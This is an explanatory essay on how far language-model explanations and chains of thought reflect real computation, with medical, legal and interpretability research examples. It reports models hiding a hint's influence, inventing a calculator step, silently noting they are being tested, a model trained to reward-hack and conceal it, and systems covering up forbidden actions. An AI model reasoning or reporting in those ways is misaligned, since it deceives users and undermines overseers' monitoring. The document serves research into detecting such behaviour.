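A hospital that only wants better diagnoses may not care whether they come from the model's answers or its explanations, but it should if it plans to rely on doctors to catch the model's mistakes. To test whether explanations help doctors do this, researchers would have to give two groups the same answers, some of them wrong, and show the explanations to only one group. They would have to count separately how often each group overrode wrong answers and correct ones.

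A bad answer can come with persuasive text. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could consult an AI. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions. These physicians averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was always accurate.

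If the planted errors had no effect on the other three cases, the physicians must have lost about 23 points on each case with a bad suggestion. The trial can't show how they would have done without AI or how much the course helped, because all of them had AI and took the course. But bad advice still lowered their scores, even after a course on evaluating AI.

One of the planted errors involved a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. A blood test had found antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, which causes muscle weakness. The AI instead suggested ALS, citing a muscle test result that was not in the information the physicians had. A physician could have caught this in seconds by looking for the test. Errors are much harder to notice when a model cites only real findings but gives them the wrong weight.

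A second meta-analysis, of experiments with generative AI, is more favourable to explanations than the first. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI's score alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). This time, the improvement over people working alone was larger in experiments where the AI explained its advice.

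The researchers treat this last finding as something to investigate further. The experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways, for instance by using stronger models, and the analysis tested many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons. An explanation that is merely persuasive can also help people do better than they would alone, because people improve whenever they copy a more accurate AI. Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar link between explanations and the pair doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

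They do report such a link for dividing a task between the person and the AI. That finding is exploratory too, but it fits the evidence about how much effort checking takes. A nurse can verify the five facts that a language model has found for a pneumonia score by looking up each one in the patient's notes, but has no such quick way to judge the model's argument for a diagnosis.

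## How far today's language models can be understood

A language model's argument for a diagnosis can be unsound, and even a sound argument may have nothing to do with how the model reached it. Models write reasons fluently either way, so a confident explanation could accompany either a real computation or a guess. To find out which, researchers mainly record the numbers inside the model while it runs, or change the question and see whether the written reasons account for the change in the answer.

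### Tracing an answer through the network

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic took the first approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that the company released in October 2024.

They could record the output of every unit, but a single unit typically responds to several unrelated things, perhaps because the model represents more concepts than it has units. So they built a more readable stand-in, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* calls a "replacement model". The method has five steps:

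1. Train a second network to imitate the layers of units in the original. In place of the units it has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time.
2. Label the features by looking at texts that activate them. One might be active whenever a text concerns Texas.
3. Run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to other features and to the next word. The result is an attribution graph, in which the features are points and their influences are arrows.
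4. Delete the points and arrows that contributed little, and group the remaining features by meaning.
5. Return to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features there, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised that Dallas and Austin go together, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The graph showed both routes. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain.

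The fifth step matters because the graph describes the imitation rather than the original model. Babic and colleagues criticized programs that explain medical AI for the same reason. Experimenting on the original model partly addresses this problem, at least for the features the researchers change.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

A simple sum gives the clearest mismatch between a model's explanation of its answer and the computation that produced it. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. The graph shows two routes running in parallel. One adds rough values, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a result near 92. The other adds only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a result ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

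When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The researchers also traced how the model produced the 95 in that conversation and found the same two routes as before.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add because training rewarded correct predictions, so it can do both well even if its description doesn't match how it adds.

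The graphs also showed the feature for adding a 6 to a 9 in an unexpected place. It was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 to 9 changed the model's answer to 1998.

### Two medical examples

The researchers gave the model a textbook case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. They asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested disturbed vision, which is a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

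Features for preeclampsia were active inside the model, though the prompt didn't mention the condition. Pregnancy contributed most to them, followed by blood pressure. Weaker features represented a rival diagnosis, disease of the gallbladder or bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits the rival diagnosis. The model's written rationale also named preeclampsia, so in this case it included at least part of the actual reason for the model's suggestion.

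Another case was harder to follow. A 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Its written rationale mentioned both heart failure and an acute blockage of the heart's blood supply. The graph connected the swollen ankles and breathlessness to heart failure, but showed only weak links between his symptoms and a blockage. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing how likely chest pain is under each diagnosis or was influenced by how quickly a blockage can kill. Asking about chest pain makes sense either way, but a doctor who read the rationale would probably assume that the model had made the comparison.

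The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those, they think they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The replacement model copies the original imperfectly, and the graphs don't explain why the model draws on one part of a prompt and not another. When the method works, a trained person usually needs an hour or two to understand a graph. A hospital couldn't do this for every patient, and for most patients it might learn little.

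Researchers also risk finding a mechanism where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately run many statistical comparisons without correcting for the number. Méloux and colleagues report that the main methods for interpreting neural networks can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is. The California experiment does some of this, since it distinguishes between two definite hypotheses about how the model reached the answer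 "Austin".

### Whether the written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

The model gave its explanation about carrying the 1 after the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is more likely to reveal the real reasons because the model takes that text as input when it produces the answer. But the text can still omit or misstate what influenced the answer.

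Lindsey and colleagues traced three such chains. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and it did use the square root of 64. The other two required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. In one of these, it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the other, the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get the final answer, and it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4. The graph showed that it had got 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning reached those instead.

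Researchers can also test for this kind of omission without opening the model. They ask a multiple-choice question once as it stands and once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the hint changes the model's answer to that option, they check whether the chain of thought admits it:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers where the reasoning admits the hint's influence / all answers that the hint changed

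Suppose a hint changes a model's answers to 40 of 200 questions, and its reasoning mentions the hint's influence for 10 of those 40. The disclosure rate is 25%. This rate excludes the other 160 questions, so a low rate doesn't mean that most of the model's reasoning is false.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test on two models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a professional shouldn't take a long, careful-looking argument as a sign of candour.

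Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. The rate was only 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with someone else's opinion.

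These rates are less precise than they look, because someone has to decide what counts as an admission. Young judged the same answers with three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For sycophancy hints, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

Which text a person reads also matters. A keyword count found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Under either explanation, a lawyer who sees only the final answer is less likely to find the hint acknowledged.

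*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to judging whether a chain of thought is faithful by checking whether it mentions a hint. Its researchers used hints such as a statement that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. They argue that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because its steps may have led to the answer even if the text doesn't record what prompted them. A chain can also mention a hint that had no effect.

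The objection is fair about the word "faithful", since an incomplete account can be true, as a checked counterfactual is. But the account often omits what a professional would most want to discount. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a client can still sue and adds, "I think the deadline has passed." If the model agrees, the lawyer needs to know whether the agreement comes from the law or from that remark. A better test than reading the model's reasoning is to ask again in a new conversation without the remark, and perhaps once more with the opposite remark.

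Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. People can read the steps a model has to write down to solve a problem, but a more capable model can do more of the work internally. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

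Chains of thought can still help catch bad behaviour. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a monitor doesn't need a perfect record of the computation, as long as the text tends to look different when a model misbehaves. A chain of thought that contains a plan to cheat on a test is good evidence of a problem, but one with no sign of wrongdoing is much weaker evidence that there isn't a problem.

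### Reasons that can be checked on their merits

The explanation about carrying the 1 did not describe what the model did, but it gave a correct way to add 36 and 59. Anyone who followed it would get 95 and could accept the answer without needing to know how the model found it. Much professional work can be checked in the same way. A lawyer can read the section of a statute that a model cites when it writes that a tenant must give two months' notice, and an accountant can redo a model's calculation.

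A person still has to check a model's citations, even confident ones, and one of the graphs suggests why. When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, it replied that it couldn't name one with confidence. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a better-known researcher, it named a famous paper that he didn't write. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name apparently did this even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. A lawyer who asks for a ruling by a famous judge might get an invented one for the same reason.

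Sometimes a developer can make the reasons a model gives the same as the computation that produces its answer. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into a short program, and running the program produces the answer. An accountant could similarly ask a model for a spreadsheet formula instead of a total. The formula might be wrong, but it would be what produced the figure. This doesn't work for questions that nobody can put into code, such as whether a witness seems honest.

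How the model reached its answer matters more when the stated reasons don't settle what the answer should be. Suppose a manager asks a model to choose between two applicants, and it picks one "because she has five years' experience in auditing". The manager confirms that she does, but the other applicant has the same experience, so the reason doesn't explain the choice. The model might have responded to the applicants' names, which the manager could test by swapping them and asking again, but it might instead have responded to their schools or hobbies.

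The law sometimes requires an explanation of the real process too. In CK's case, the credit company had to explain how it had actually assessed her. A company that let a language model make such decisions probably couldn't meet this requirement by forwarding the model's own reasons. It would need separate evidence that those reasons had determined the result.

### The state of mechanistic interpretability

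Attribution graphs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a network produce its behaviour. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that the gap may widen as models grow. They also cover several known faults in methods that extract features from a network. For example, training the same method again from a different random start may produce different features, so someone who finds a feature for preeclampsia can't assume that it is a basic part of the model.

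Two of the leading teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, written by Smith and seven colleagues in December 2025, describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems whose solutions it could test in practice. A year later Lindsey, who led the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had long aimed to break networks into readable components and fully describe how they interact. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help with safety within six to 18 months.

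One reason for the change is that Claude and other systems have, according to Lindsey, attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted. That doesn't require a complete theory of the model, just as investigating an air accident doesn't require a complete theory of turbulence.

Translating a model's internal activity into text has turned out to be more tractable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do it. At each point in a text, the model holds a long list of numbers, h. One copy of the model learns to turn h into a written description. A second copy sees only the description and has to reconstruct the numbers:

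h → description → ĥ

Training rewards the two copies together for making ĥ as close as possible to h. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain a lot of information about the original numbers. The process is a little like describing a painting over the telephone to someone who has to paint it.

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or true, so the two copies could settle on odd phrases that only they can decode, or include false details that don't harm the reconstruction. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested, and they used other methods to confirm what the descriptions suggested. In checks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested but had not written this. In a separate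 benchmark, AI agents with these descriptions did better than agents without them at finding out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave.

The descriptions also revealed facts about users, such as their sex or occupation, that the model had inferred from context. A bank might use such descriptions to check whether a model has guessed an applicant's sex from a letter that doesn't mention it. But finding such a guess wouldn't show that it affected the decision. Barez and colleagues caution against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in a network. The bank would have to rewrite the clues in the letter and see whether the decision changed.

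Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, because the model's written reasoning may reveal less in future.

### Whether safety needs knowledge of mechanisms

Philosophers disagree about whether this research aims for the right kind of understanding. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook argue that most work on explainable AI divides the problem into pieces and never shows how a trained system works as a whole. They think people need this functional understanding to make systems safe. They argue that researchers should seek it with the coordinated strategies biologists use to discover how the parts of an organism work together.

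Work on a model with a planted fault provides some support for examining models' internals. Researchers had trained the model to exploit known flaws in the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this when asked. For example, after writing a poem, it would add an unwanted verse about the task. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature representing those flaws that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. In one example, suppressing this and related features reduced the chance of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. A tester could have noticed the odd verses, but would have had trouble telling from the answers alone that the same tendency caused other habits, such as telling people to call the emergency services. However, the researchers knew roughly what to look for, and an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't.

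London and Durán, who defend relying on tested performance, give reasons to doubt that safety requires understanding how a model works. London's example of radical mastectomy suggests that a clear account of how something works can't replace a test of whether it does. A description of a mechanism is useful only if it helps people predict or change what a system does. Barez and colleagues organise their survey around whether understanding how models work makes them safer, and they list the question of when such understanding is necessary among the open problems.

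A more serious difficulty for Kästner and Crook is that the whole model may be too complex for anyone to understand. The most consistent finding about Claude 3.5 Haiku was how complicated it is even when doing simple tasks. Lindsey and colleagues write that describing its mechanisms faithfully seems to require an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Like the complete record of every multiplication that Creel criticized, such a graph would be accurate but wouldn't show what matters. Any account a person can follow will have to leave things out, and someone will then have to show that the omissions don't matter for safety. Biologists face the same problem, and medicine has benefited from partial knowledge of the body, but doctors also test treatments in trials.

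How much understanding is enough depends on the claim it has to support. To show that a model has a fault, one well-tested mechanism will do. To show that a model has no dangerous fault, researchers need to know how often their search would miss one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden fault, and a search never raises a false alarm. If the search would find the fault only 25% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to

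(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%

If a model has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and a search would find that fault 95% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.6%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting faults in models and asking other people to find them, although real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers said they thought their method was quite likely to miss an important problem, so a clean result should reassure people only a little.

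Kästner and Crook are probably right that explaining one output at a time won't make a system safe. But a partial understanding with a known error rate seems a more realistic aim than a full one, and regulators could judge it by much the same standards as any other test.

### How far "black box" still fits

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, use the neuroscientist David Marr's scheme for studying the brain, which distinguishes the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Neuroscientists struggle to understand the brain's physical parts, but engineers know exactly how computer chips work. They also know every arithmetical operation in a language model, and they chose the training goal. But they mostly don't know the procedure the model learned, and they often can't predict its abilities from what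 they do know.

The term "black box" fits some tasks better than others, even for a single model. Researchers know a good deal about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers but far less about how a model summarises a contract. They can't yet predict which tasks they will be able to explain.

The term "black box" describes a language model better for some people than for others. A developer can record the model's internal activity, translate some of it into text and alter it to see what happens, so for the developer the model is no longer quite a black box. It still is for a doctor or lawyer who uses it through a company's service. Reading the model's chain of thought doesn't change this, because the chain of thought is another output. They can check its claims about the law or the patient, but they have little direct evidence about whether its account of the model's own reasoning is true.
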